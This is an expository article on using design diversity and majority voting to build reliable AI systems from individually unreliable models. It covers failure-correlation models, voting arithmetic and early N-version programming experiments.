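# Diversity as a way to build trustworthy AI systems from untrustworthy AI components

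## The idea and its terms: reliable systems from unreliable parts

Fault tolerance is the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems working when some of their parts fail. One of its oldest techniques is to give several parts the same task and combine their results, so that a fault in one part does not necessarily make the whole system fail. In AI, the parts are trained models, such as language models and image classifiers, and developers cannot yet guarantee that any one of them will behave correctly on every input. Several researchers have therefore proposed building trustworthy AI systems from individually untrusted models by choosing models that fail on different inputs.

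The strongest form of the claim is that such a system can be more trustworthy than its best part. The US National Research Council's *Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), a study of networked computer systems, introduced the name "trustworthiness amplifiers" for these designs. Its committee compared them to two beams that hold 200 pounds each but more than 400 when laminated together. The committee wrote that the parts do not have to be especially reliable, provided they fail independently.

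*The Six Sigma Agent* (January 2026) quantifies the same claim for language models. If each of n models errs with probability p, a vote among them errs with probability on the order of p^⌈n/2⌉. With up to thirteen models voting, the reported error rate falls from 50,000 per million to 3.4 per million. The formula holds only if the errors are independent. If all the models make the same errors, the vote errs with probability p no matter how many models vote.

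Fred Schneider, who chaired the 1999 committee, later defined a trustworthy system in *Schneider on Security* (2007) as one that does everything its users expect and nothing they do not expect, despite failed components, attacks, operator errors and software flaws. The definition also requires a compelling basis for believing that the system will do so. An unmeasured assumption about how models fail therefore weakens the case for trusting a system, even if the assumption is true.

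### Terms

A component is one model or program inside a larger system. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a system whose components work in sequence. One finds the European Chemicals Agency's web page on a substance, the next turns the page into images, and the last reads the images and lists the substance's official hazard statements. The researchers ran three models side by side for the last step: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. These models are versions, which are components developed separately for the same task.

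Redundancy means having more than one component do the same task, even if the components are identical, such as three copies of GPT-5-mini. Diversity means that the components differ. It improves reliability only where it makes them fail on different inputs. If two models from different companies, with different internal designs, both misread a page, their differences don't help on that page.

The adjudicator turns several outputs into one decision. In the chemical system, it is a vote that keeps each hazard statement that at least two models report. Other systems use a judge model that picks among answers, or a rule to stop whenever the versions disagree.

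A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input. A common cause is a single source that makes several versions fail together, such as an ambiguous sentence in a prompt they all receive or an error in text they all learned from. It can also be in an earlier component. If the component that makes the images cuts off the bottom of the page, all three readers miss the same statements, and a fourth reader using the same images would miss them too.

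### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three versions each fail on 10% of inputs, and an adjudicator follows the majority. For simplicity, assume the vote is wrong whenever at least two versions are wrong. Under failure independence, where one version's failure on an input does not change the probability that another fails on it, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Exactly two fail with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027. The vote therefore fails on 2.8% of inputs. In general, if three independent versions each fail with probability p, the vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. With five independent versions that each fail on 10% of inputs, the vote fails on about 0.9% of inputs, and with seven, about 0.3%.

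This is the Condorcet jury theorem: if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes the theorem as the older of two lineages, alongside the engineering work. If the versions are identical, they all fail on the same 10% of inputs, so the vote fails on those inputs too. If their failures overlap in other ways, the vote's failure rate will be different.

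| Three versions, each failing on 10% of inputs | Majority vote fails on |
|---|---|
| No two ever fail on the same input | 0% |
| Failures are independent | 2.8% |
| All three fail on exactly the same inputs | 10% |
| Every failing input defeats exactly two of the three | 15% |

Testing each version alone would show a 10% failure rate in every row. The first row shows that a vote can do better than it would if the versions failed independently. A designer would get this benefit if they could make the versions fail together less often than chance would predict. The last row is contrived, but it shows that a vote can do worse than any of its members.

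The adjudicator's rule also matters. If two independent versions are each wrong on 10% of inputs and the system stops when they disagree, a wrong answer gets through on at most 1% of inputs, and the system halts on 18%. That may be acceptable for a machine that can halt safely, but not for an aircraft in flight.

Versions are seldom equally good, so a vote should be compared with the best of them, which is the one a designer would deploy without redundancy. On substances with two or more hazard statements, Tunctürk and colleagues recorded no failures in 70 runs for GPT-5-mini, 7 in 69 for Gemini and 30 in 70 for Qwen. The vote failed once in 70 runs, far less often than Qwen but with no clear improvement on GPT-5-mini. The sample was only seven substances, each repeated ten times, which is too small to settle whether the vote or GPT-5-mini was better. But if versions failed independently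 at rates of 0%, 10% and 43%, their vote would fail on about 4% of inputs, more often than the best version alone.

### From relays to programs

The formula 3p² − 2p³ appears in lectures on hardware that the mathematician John von Neumann gave at Caltech in January 1952 and published in 1956, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His components are idealised relays or neurons, each of which misfires with a small probability ε. The output of any machine comes from some last component, so the machine cannot be more reliable than that component. Within this limit, von Neumann proposed feeding the same information to three identical machines and sending their outputs to a "majority organ", which is itself a component and misfires like the rest. If each machine errs with probability η, the combination errs with probability

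ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With a perfect voter and η at 10%, this gives the 2.8% in the table. A voter that fails 1% of the time raises it to 3.7%, and one that fails about 7.6% of the time cancels the whole gain. If ε is one sixth or more, repeating the procedure does not help, and the error rate approaches 50%. For language models, Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that an adjudicator failing on 5% of demands would largely erase the vote's advantage over the middle one of their three models.

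Tripling at every step also requires far too many components. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them, which von Neumann estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe. His better design, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle and reads the bundle as "yes" when at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and as "no" when at most 7% do. With components that misfire 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in roughly 3% of operations and a bundle of 10,000 in a few per ten billion. No single final component limits the result any longer, because the bundle contains many of them. A machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run eight hours between errors, which he judged impractical with the technology of the day.

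Von Neumann assumed that components misfire independently, though he admitted it would be "a good deal more realistic" to assume that their failures depend on each other and on the state of the network. Even under this assumption, errors on the wires of his multiplexed design might not be independent, because the circuit splits single wires into three branches that carry the same error. He added stages that shuffle the bundle at random so that the inputs to each majority organ come from different places.

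His three machines could be identical because their faults were random misfires, which can affect one copy and not another. A design mistake, however, is present in every copy. The science writer Dionysius Lardner, quoted by the National Research Council, described the remedy in 1834, when computers were people. He recommended having "separate and independent computers" do the same calculation, preferably by different methods. Elmendorf applied the idea to software in 1972 and called it "fault-tolerant programming".

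Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis gave the idea its lasting form in 1977 as N-version programming. A customer writes one specification, and two or more teams each write a program to meet it without talking to each other, ideally using different algorithms and programming languages. The programs then run together, and an adjudicator compares their results at fixed points. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that independent effort would make identical faults in two versions much less likely. In 1984 Avizienis suggested that even versions that had skipped the usual testing might combine into highly reliable software at lower cost. Safety engineers have tended to be more cautious. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls diversity "a protection against uncertainty" and says designers use more of it as the uncertainty or the consequences of failure grow.

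The conjecture is about how people work, and people who work independently can still produce components that fail together. In 1999 the National Research Council cited an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that cast doubt on the conjecture. Its committee stated the requirement more generally: assuming that components fail independently means assuming they are diverse enough for each fault or attack to disable only one of them. Physically separate processors with separate power supplies nearly meet this requirement for random hardware failures, but copies of one program fall far short of it for design errors, because an input that breaks one copy breaks them all. The committee left open how to measure the similarity of two implementations and how to find out how many weaknesses they share.

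### The argument restated for AI

Machine-learning researchers adopted N-version designs before the general argument reached their field. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) cites a 2019 workshop paper by Machida on N-version machine learning. Two Ukrainian engineers, Kharchenko and Odarushchenko, stated the general argument in *Trustworthy AI Systems from Untrustworthy Components* (2024). They adapt von Neumann's title to successive generations of engineering: "reliable devices from unreliable relays" in the 1950s, dependable IT infrastructure from undependable systems by the 2010s, and most recently trustworthy AI systems from untrustworthy components.

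The model system has two channels, either of which can do the job alone, and a mechanism that checks them and switches between them. Each channel runs a version of the AI component. A version handles some inputs correctly, its behaviour is uncertain on others, and it may act unsafely on the rest. If both channels run the same version, they share the same unsafe inputs, so the second channel protects only against breakdowns. If they run versions with different network structures, training methods or datasets, the two channels may both act unsafely only on inputs that are unsafe for both versions. The same is true of uncertain inputs.

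The probability that the system works is then the product of three probabilities: that the channels are running, that the input does not fall in one of the dangerous sets, and that the checking mechanism works. Adding a second version raises the second probability by shrinking the dangerous sets to the inputs that are dangerous for both versions. In the worked example, 10% of inputs are uncertain or unsafe for a single version and 2% for both, so the risk falls by a factor of five.

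Kharchenko and Odarushchenko assume the 2% overlap rather than measuring it on a pair of models. Independent failures would give an overlap of 1% and a tenfold gain, while two versions with the same blind spots would give an overlap of 10% and no gain. The example shows how much a given overlap would help, but not whether anyone can achieve it. It also estimates probabilities by counting inputs, which treats every input as equally likely in use. The 2% of possible road scenes on which both versions fail could make up far more than 2% of the scenes a car meets on a wet evening.

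The formula also assumes that the system can recognise which version has failed. In the example, each version is uncertain or unsafe on 8% of inputs where the other is fine, and the formula counts all of these inputs, 16% in total, as successes. But the channels' built-in tests determine whether hardware and software are running, so they would not catch a network that confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. If the system can't tell which version has failed, it could stop whenever the two disagree. This would preserve the fivefold gain in safety, but the system would halt on about one input in six. Adding a third version and taking a vote would avoid most of these halts. If each pair of versions failed together on 2% of inputs, the vote would fail on between 2% and 6% of inputs, depending on how far the three overlaps coincide.

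The paper predicts that checking will be less reliable with two versions than with one, but its example assumes equal reliability. The middle factor rises from 90% to 98% in the example, so a checker about 8% less reliable would cancel the benefit.

Kharchenko and Odarushchenko also distinguish diversity in the models from diversity in the equipment around them. Using different processors and programming languages protects against faults in the processors and the conventional code, but not against a trained model's unpredictable behaviour. They give driverless vehicles as an example where engineers have diversified the equipment without protecting against unpredictable model behaviour.

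### Which properties diversity can improve

Reliability is the property with the clearest arithmetic, but people want many others from an AI system. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko review a list of them and judge that diversity can help with accuracy, safety, robustness (steady behaviour when inputs vary) and resilience. All four suit a scheme in which one version works correctly where another does not.

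They answer "no" for explainability, because anyone explaining a decision must now account for several models and an adjudicator. They also answer "no" for ethics and lawfulness, but say diversity could help if the versions reacted differently to situations with ethically or legally unacceptable options. For a driverless car, this would need a careful list of such situations and several models developed by different techniques. They leave that work to future research.

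In security, extra versions can protect the integrity of results and keep a service available, but they can harm confidentiality because of what the authors call the rule of the "weak link". Each version that handles a medical record is another place the record can leak from, and voting on the outputs cannot undo a disclosure by one compromised version. The National Research Council had already made the same point about replicated databases, adding that cryptographic methods that split a secret among several machines can sometimes reduce the exposure.

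### What changes when the components are learned

A fault in an ordinary program is something a person wrote or forgot to write. A reviewer can in principle find the line, see why it is wrong and look for the same mistake in another team's program. The faults of a trained model come from an automatic process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers to fit data, and they are not in any particular line of code. Reading two models' source code will therefore not reveal whether they share a fault. An assessor has to run both models on many inputs and compare where they go wrong, and that comparison covers only the inputs tried.

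Teams in N-version programming work from a shared written specification, and an ambiguity in it can become a common cause of failure. For a trained model, the training data plays much of that role. Mislabelled images or a popular falsehood in the data can lead several models to learn the same error, even when each has learned its data perfectly.

Separate developers may also draw on the same data. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) recommends using models that differ in algorithm, architecture, hardware and training data, ideally from different vendors. It applies a rule from distributed computing that 3f + 1 components can tolerate f arbitrarily faulty ones, so four models can tolerate one faulty model. The rule doesn't give the probability that the number of faulty models will stay within this limit. If two of the four models learned the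 same mistake from the same web pages, the system exceeds its limit on every input where the mistake matters, even if the two came from different companies.

The amount of data that different developers' models share is usually not public, but recent papers no longer assume independence by default. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves the familiar majority-vote theorem for independent errors, then states that overlapping training data prevents full independence. Programs written by language models already show this lack of independence. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), voting achieved less than half the gain that independence would have given.

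## What mathematical models show about diverse components

Two teams that never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this effect with probability in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In their model, programs fail together even if the teams share no code and the specification is unambiguous.

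### Hard inputs make separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee treated the development of a version as a random draw from all the programs that a development process might produce, some of them more likely than others. For a trained model, the draw would be from all the models that one training recipe might produce from different random starting points. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on input x. They also treated inputs as random, with the same frequencies as in real use.

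The probability that one version fails on a random input is the average difficulty, E[θ]. Now fix one input x and draw two versions separately. Each fails with probability θ(x), and neither draw affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives E[θ²] as the probability that both fail on a random input. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

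E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is what the probability of joint failure would be if failures were independent. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and an average pair fails together more often than it would if failures were independent.

Suppose the probability θ that a version fails is 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 10%. One version fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, about seven times the 0.35% expected if their failures were independent. The versions fail independently on any given input, but their failures are correlated when the input isn't known in advance. If one version fails, the input is probably one of the hard 10%, so the probability that the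 other also fails rises from 5.9% to 43%.

Eckhardt and Lee explained this with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails on 26% of tosses rather than 25%, because they share the condition.

Failures can be even more strongly dependent when versions have low failure rates. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs and four possible versions. Every version handles the most common input, which accounts for 99% of demands. On the other four inputs, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. On average, a single version fails on 0.58% of demands and a pair fails together on 0.37%, so adding a second version prevents only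 about a third of the failures, compared with more than 99% if versions failed independently.

Votes are also less reliable when the same inputs are hard for many versions. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail. If failures were independent, a vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under the model, reaching that failure rate takes seventeen versions. Eckhardt and Lee had to make up the difficulties in this example because nobody had measured any.

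### Two processes with different difficulties

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each development process now has its own difficulty function. On a given input x, a version from process A and a version from process B both fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives

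P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If the two difficulty functions are identical, the covariance is the variance of θ, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

Suppose process A has the difficulties from the earlier example, 0.5 on a tenth of inputs and 0.01 on the rest, and process B has the same pattern but finds a different tenth hard. Then 80% of inputs are easy for both processes and 20% are hard for exactly one. A pair with one component from each process fails together on 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.11% of inputs, which is less often than if their failures were independent.

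| Each version fails on 5.9% of inputs | Two versions fail together on | Majority vote of three fails on |
|---|---|---|
| All versions come from one process | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Failures are independent | 0.35% | 1.0% |
| Each version comes from a process with its own hard inputs | 0.11% | 0.32% |

The gain from pairing A with B depends on how much their hard inputs overlap. If a tenth of B's hard inputs are also hard for A, the overlap expected by chance, both fail on 0.35% of inputs, the same rate as if their failures were independent. If half of B's hard inputs are also hard for A, both fail on 1.3% of inputs.

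In this model, diversity means that different inputs are difficult for different versions. Programming languages, network architectures and suppliers are not in the formula, so they affect joint failures only by changing which inputs are hard for each version.

Even versions that receive different inputs may share difficulties. A reactor's protection system, for example, can monitor temperature in one channel and pressure in another. Engineers call this functional diversity and often consider it stronger than writing the software twice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, extended the model to such systems and concluded that the channels' failures will probably still be positively correlated. Functional diversity may be a good way to improve reliability, but it does not justify multiplying the two channels' failure rates to estimate how often both fail together.

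Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from two sets of experimental data. The correlation was positive in one set and negative in the other, though Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case "rather a contrived one". They expect positive correlation in practice and see no current way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application.

Using two processes still guarantees a limited benefit. Since 2θ_Aθ_B never exceeds θ_A² + θ_B², the versions in a mixed pair fail together no more often than the average of the rates for an A–A pair and a B–B pair. If A–A and B–B pairs are equally good, a mixed pair is at least as good. But if B's versions are much less reliable, a mixed pair can be worse than two versions from A. Two mediocre processes whose versions tend to fail on very different inputs can also produce a better pair than the two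 best processes. A manager would need detailed figures for all the processes to know which case applies, and Littlewood and colleagues note that such figures are usually missing.

The guarantee does not cover majority votes. Suppose three processes produce equally reliable versions, and any input that makes a version fail makes all versions from exactly two of the processes fail. A vote among one version from each process then fails 1.5 times as often as a vote among three versions from a single process.

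Testing can also change the difficulties. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, modelled versions whose developers find and fix faults before release. If every fix is perfect, difficulty can only fall, but it may become more or less even across inputs. Some kinds of testing improve each version while making the versions less diverse. For example, if developers run two versions side by side and investigate only the inputs on which the outputs differ, they will miss the faults that produce the same wrong output in both, which voting cannot catch either. A benchmark that many AI developers use to find and fix weaknesses could have a similar effect, because the weaknesses it misses would remain in all their models.

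### Why more voters stop helping

Researchers often summarise the dependence between versions as the correlation ρ between their failures. It is 0 if two versions fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same inputs. In the example where one process produces versions that fail on 5.9% of inputs, ρ is about 0.39. By coincidence, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the same average correlation among nine language models judging the same items.

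Suppose N versions vote, each is right with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the number of correct votes is the sum of N individual variances, each p(1 − p), and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

If ρ is zero, this shrinks towards zero as N grows. Otherwise, N voters reduce the variance only as much as

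N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters would. With 15 voters and a correlation of 0.4, this effective number is 15/6.6, or about 2.3. It can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here, so even a million more voters would add only 0.2. Smaller correlations also matter in large groups. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten independent ones.

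Condorcet's jury theorem gives a much stronger result than this, but only for independent voters. Karge (2026) notes in *Bridging Dependence* that the theorem also assumes voters are equally competent and choose between two options. To relax the independence assumption, Karge uses an older model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgement. If the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π².

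Suppose each voter is right 90% of the time and copies a shared opinion leader with probability π. Karge's condition guarantees that the majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, as long as π is below 0.44, which corresponds to a correlation between voters below 0.20. If π is higher, a large group errs whenever the leader does, which is on 10% of questions, so the group is no better than one voter. A popular web page that many models learned from could have the same effect as the leader.

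The effective number of voters describes how widely the share of correct votes varies, but not how likely the share is to fall below half, which is when a majority vote fails. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates this probability by assuming that the number of correct votes follows a bell curve. For 15 voters who are each right 90% of the time and whose votes have a correlation of 0.4, the estimated failure rate is 2.2%. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) derives an upper limit without this assumption, and for the same voters the limit is about 20%.

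The gap is wide because individual accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine the accuracy of the majority, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out. With three voters, let D be the average probability that a pair fails together and F the probability that all three fail. The sum over the three pairs, 3D, counts each triple failure three times, so the vote fails with probability 3D − 2F. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) uses this identity to analyse groups of language models. If each voter fails on 10% of inputs and every pair has a correlation of 0.4, D is 4.6%, but F could be anything from 0% to 4.6%, so the vote could fail on anywhere from 13.8% of inputs down to 4.6%.

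*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gets an exact answer for three voters by assuming that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The majority's accuracy then falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ at zero correlation to p when the voters are identical. In the example above, the vote would fail on 8.1% of inputs. Other distributions with the same correlation give different answers.

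When enough versions vote, the majority is almost always right on inputs where θ(x) is below 0.5 and almost always wrong where it is above 0.5, because θ(x) determines whether most versions are right on x. As N grows, the vote's failure rate therefore approaches the share of inputs with a difficulty above 0.5, plus half the share at exactly 0.5. Eckhardt and Lee derived this limit for software.

Two development processes could each produce versions that fail on 10% of inputs on average, with a correlation of 0.4 between their failures. In the first, 22% of inputs each cause 46% of versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A majority vote among enough of these versions almost never fails. In the second, 18% of inputs each cause 51% of versions to fail, and the rest each cause about 1% to fail. A majority vote among a very large number of these versions fails on 18% of inputs, compared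 with 10% for a single version. Correlation limits how much adding versions can reduce the variance in the fraction that fail, but the failure rate of a very large vote depends on how many inputs cause most versions to fail.

The optimal number of voters can also be small. In the earlier process, 90% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.01. If the difficulty of the remaining inputs rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a single version fails on 6.9% of all inputs, a vote of three on 6.5%, a vote of five on 6.8% and a vote of seven on 7.1%. The rate approaches 10% as more versions join. A vote of three already removes most failures on the easy inputs, and each further pair of versions mainly makes a wrong majority on the hard inputs more likely. Eckhardt and Lee found an example in which seven versions are best. They also proved that voting is, on average, at least as reliable as a single version if no input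 makes more than half of the versions fail.

Some models imply that a vote always has a minimum failure rate. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that each model's judgement combines a private influence with a shared one, and that both follow bell curves. The shared influence is occasionally strong enough to mislead most of the models at once. If each model is right with probability p, an unlimited majority still fails with probability

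Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying scores, which is not the same number as the correlation between their failures. For models that are right 80% of the time, a score correlation of 0.6 gives a minimum failure rate of 14%. That correlation is close to the average that Li and Hai measured between openly available models from different families.

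These minimum failure rates apply to majority votes. In some systems, such as a reactor that any one channel can shut down, a dangerous failure requires every version to fail. Adding versions to such a system keeps reducing dangerous failures as long as no input makes all of them fail. In the example with a difficulty of 0.5 on the hard inputs, three versions fail together on 1.3% of inputs and five on 0.3%. If the versions failed independently, three would fail together on 0.02%. Adding versions also causes more false alarms, since any one version can stop the system.

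### Averaging numerical predictions

When models output numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature, the adjudicator can average them. The effect of disagreement is then exact. Let f₁ to f_N be the predictions, f̄ their average and y the true value. Each member's error can be split into two parts, f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y). After squaring and averaging over the members, the cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

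(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)².

An ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby introduced this decomposition to research on neural-network ensembles in 1995.

Suppose the true value is 10 and three models predict 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. The predictions differ from their average, 11, by 3, 0 and 3, so the disagreement term, which is the average squared difference, is 6. The ensemble predicts 11, and its squared error is 7 − 6 = 1.

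Since disagreement is never negative, the ensemble is never worse than its average member on this measure. Extra disagreement reduces the ensemble's error by the same amount if the average member error stays the same, but a designer can seldom change one without changing the other. If the third model predicts 20 instead of 14, disagreement rises from 6 to 26, while the average member error rises from 7 to 35. The ensemble's error rises from 1 to 9, and the model that predicted 11 would have done better alone. Training models to disagree therefore helps only if it raises disagreement more than it raises the average member error. Averaging cannot remove an error that all members share in the same direction, because such an error adds nothing to disagreement.

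The identity holds for averages and squared error, but not for votes on right and wrong answers, where a member that disagrees may turn a correct majority into an incorrect one. Votes do involve a similar trade-off. *Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) derives the accuracy of a majority vote among classifiers that are equally accurate and equally correlated with each other. In its model, the vote improves if correlation falls or individual accuracy rises while the other stays the same. An intervention that lowers both could make the vote better or worse.

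### A complex channel paired with a simple one

To get around the unknown covariance, Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, propose estimating the probability that the simpler channel contains no fault that could ever cause a critical failure, rather than how often it fails. They call a channel with no such fault "perfect". Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and is much simpler.

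Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, meaning an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The probability that the system fails on a random demand is then at most

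p_A × p_B.

Multiplying is valid here because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. If A fails, the demand is probably a hard one, which would make an ordinary second channel more likely to fail too. But B either contains a fault or doesn't, regardless of how hard the demand is, so the calculation includes no covariance between difficulty functions.

Assessors' beliefs about A and B can still be dependent. If A fails during testing, they may suspect that everyone misunderstood the safety requirements, which would also make them doubt B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes that would defeat both channels. If the probability is 1 in 1,000 for A's failure, 1 in 100 for B's imperfection and 1 in 100,000 for C, the system's failure probability is at most about 2 in 100,000. Half of this comes from C, and improving either channel would not reduce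 that half. Assessors must therefore still judge how likely common causes are, but they can do so by choosing a single cautious value for C.

A later method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo does not assume that the assessors' beliefs are independent. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the probability that B is imperfect is below 1 in 10,000, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands.

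A 1% probability that B is imperfect means a 99% chance that B catches every critical failure of A and a 1% chance that it may catch none, which is different from a 1% failure rate. An assessor of one reactor may need only the average over these two cases. But if a manufacturer installs the same simple channel in 10,000 vehicles, a design fault in it would leave all of them exposed.

A trained model could serve as channel A if testers can estimate its failure rate under realistic conditions. It would be a poor candidate for channel B, because the evidence that channel B is perfect comes from a simple design, extensive analysis and, ideally, a formal proof that the program meets its specification. Channel B therefore has to check something that engineers can define exactly, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance, as simple monitors on some aircraft already do. Nobody has an equally exact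 definition of a truthful answer or a harmless plan. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk from false alarms separately, because a channel B that can shut the system down may do so when nothing is wrong.

Littlewood and colleagues describe another bound that does not use a correlation and applies to two ordinary versions. They assume that each possible fault enters each version independently. The probability that both versions fail is then at most the failure rate of one version multiplied by the probability of the most likely fault. If a version fails on at most 1% of inputs and no fault has more than a 5% chance of being present, the probability that both fail is at most 0.05%. This bound may offer little for models trained on similar data, because almost every model might learn a widespread falsehood, making the probability of that fault close to 1.

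### What the formulas need from measurement

Estimating θ(x) directly would require producing many versions by the same process and running them all on x. Littlewood and colleagues considered this unrealistic for ordinary software projects, where each extra version requires another team of programmers. It is easier with small machine learning models, which a developer can retrain hundreds of times from different random starting points, but the largest models are too expensive to train repeatedly.

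Even if the difficulty function were known perfectly, it would describe only the average pair of versions. A particular pair might share no failing inputs, even if the process that produced it usually produces pairs that do, or the two versions might be unusually similar. The probability that both versions in a pair fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance between their failures across inputs. Testers can estimate that covariance by running both versions on the same inputs, but the estimate holds only if inputs occur in use with the same frequencies as in the test.

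Ruling out rare joint failures takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. These numbers are the same for a diverse pair as for a single program. An assessor can't use theory to claim the same reliability with fewer tests, because theory doesn't give the covariance between two real models.

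## Experiments with independently written programs, by people and by AI

Since the late 1970s, researchers have measured how often programs fail together by having several programmers each write a program from the same specification, then running all the programs on the same tests. When programs fail on the same test, researchers can usually trace the failures to particular mistakes in the code.

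### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the decision program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points are too far apart to fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

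Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in California each wrote a version of the same program in Pascal. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work, gave them fifteen worked examples, and accepted a version once it passed 200 random tests. They used a different set of tests for each version, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that versions shared. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs, which they equated with about twenty years of operation. They counted a version as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs differed from a reference program's.

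Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If version i fails with probability p_i and failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). The probability P₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of P₀p_i/(1 − p_i) over all the versions. Two or more versions should then fail together on a share 1 − P₀ − P₁ of inputs. With the measured failure rates, this comes to 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations higher. Knight and Leveson needed a difference of only 2.33 standard deviations to reject independence with 99% confidence.

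Chance is an even worse explanation for failures shared by three or more versions. At these failure rates, three or more independent versions should fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs. In the experiment, they did so on 704 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. Versions from different universities also failed together. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one California version failed on all of them.

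Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one version. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. Both comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes differ at the six significant digits the specification required. Other students, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered only one of the two ways this can happen. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did.

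### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph did not accept the experiment as a valid test of their method. Nearly five years after first publishing their results, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

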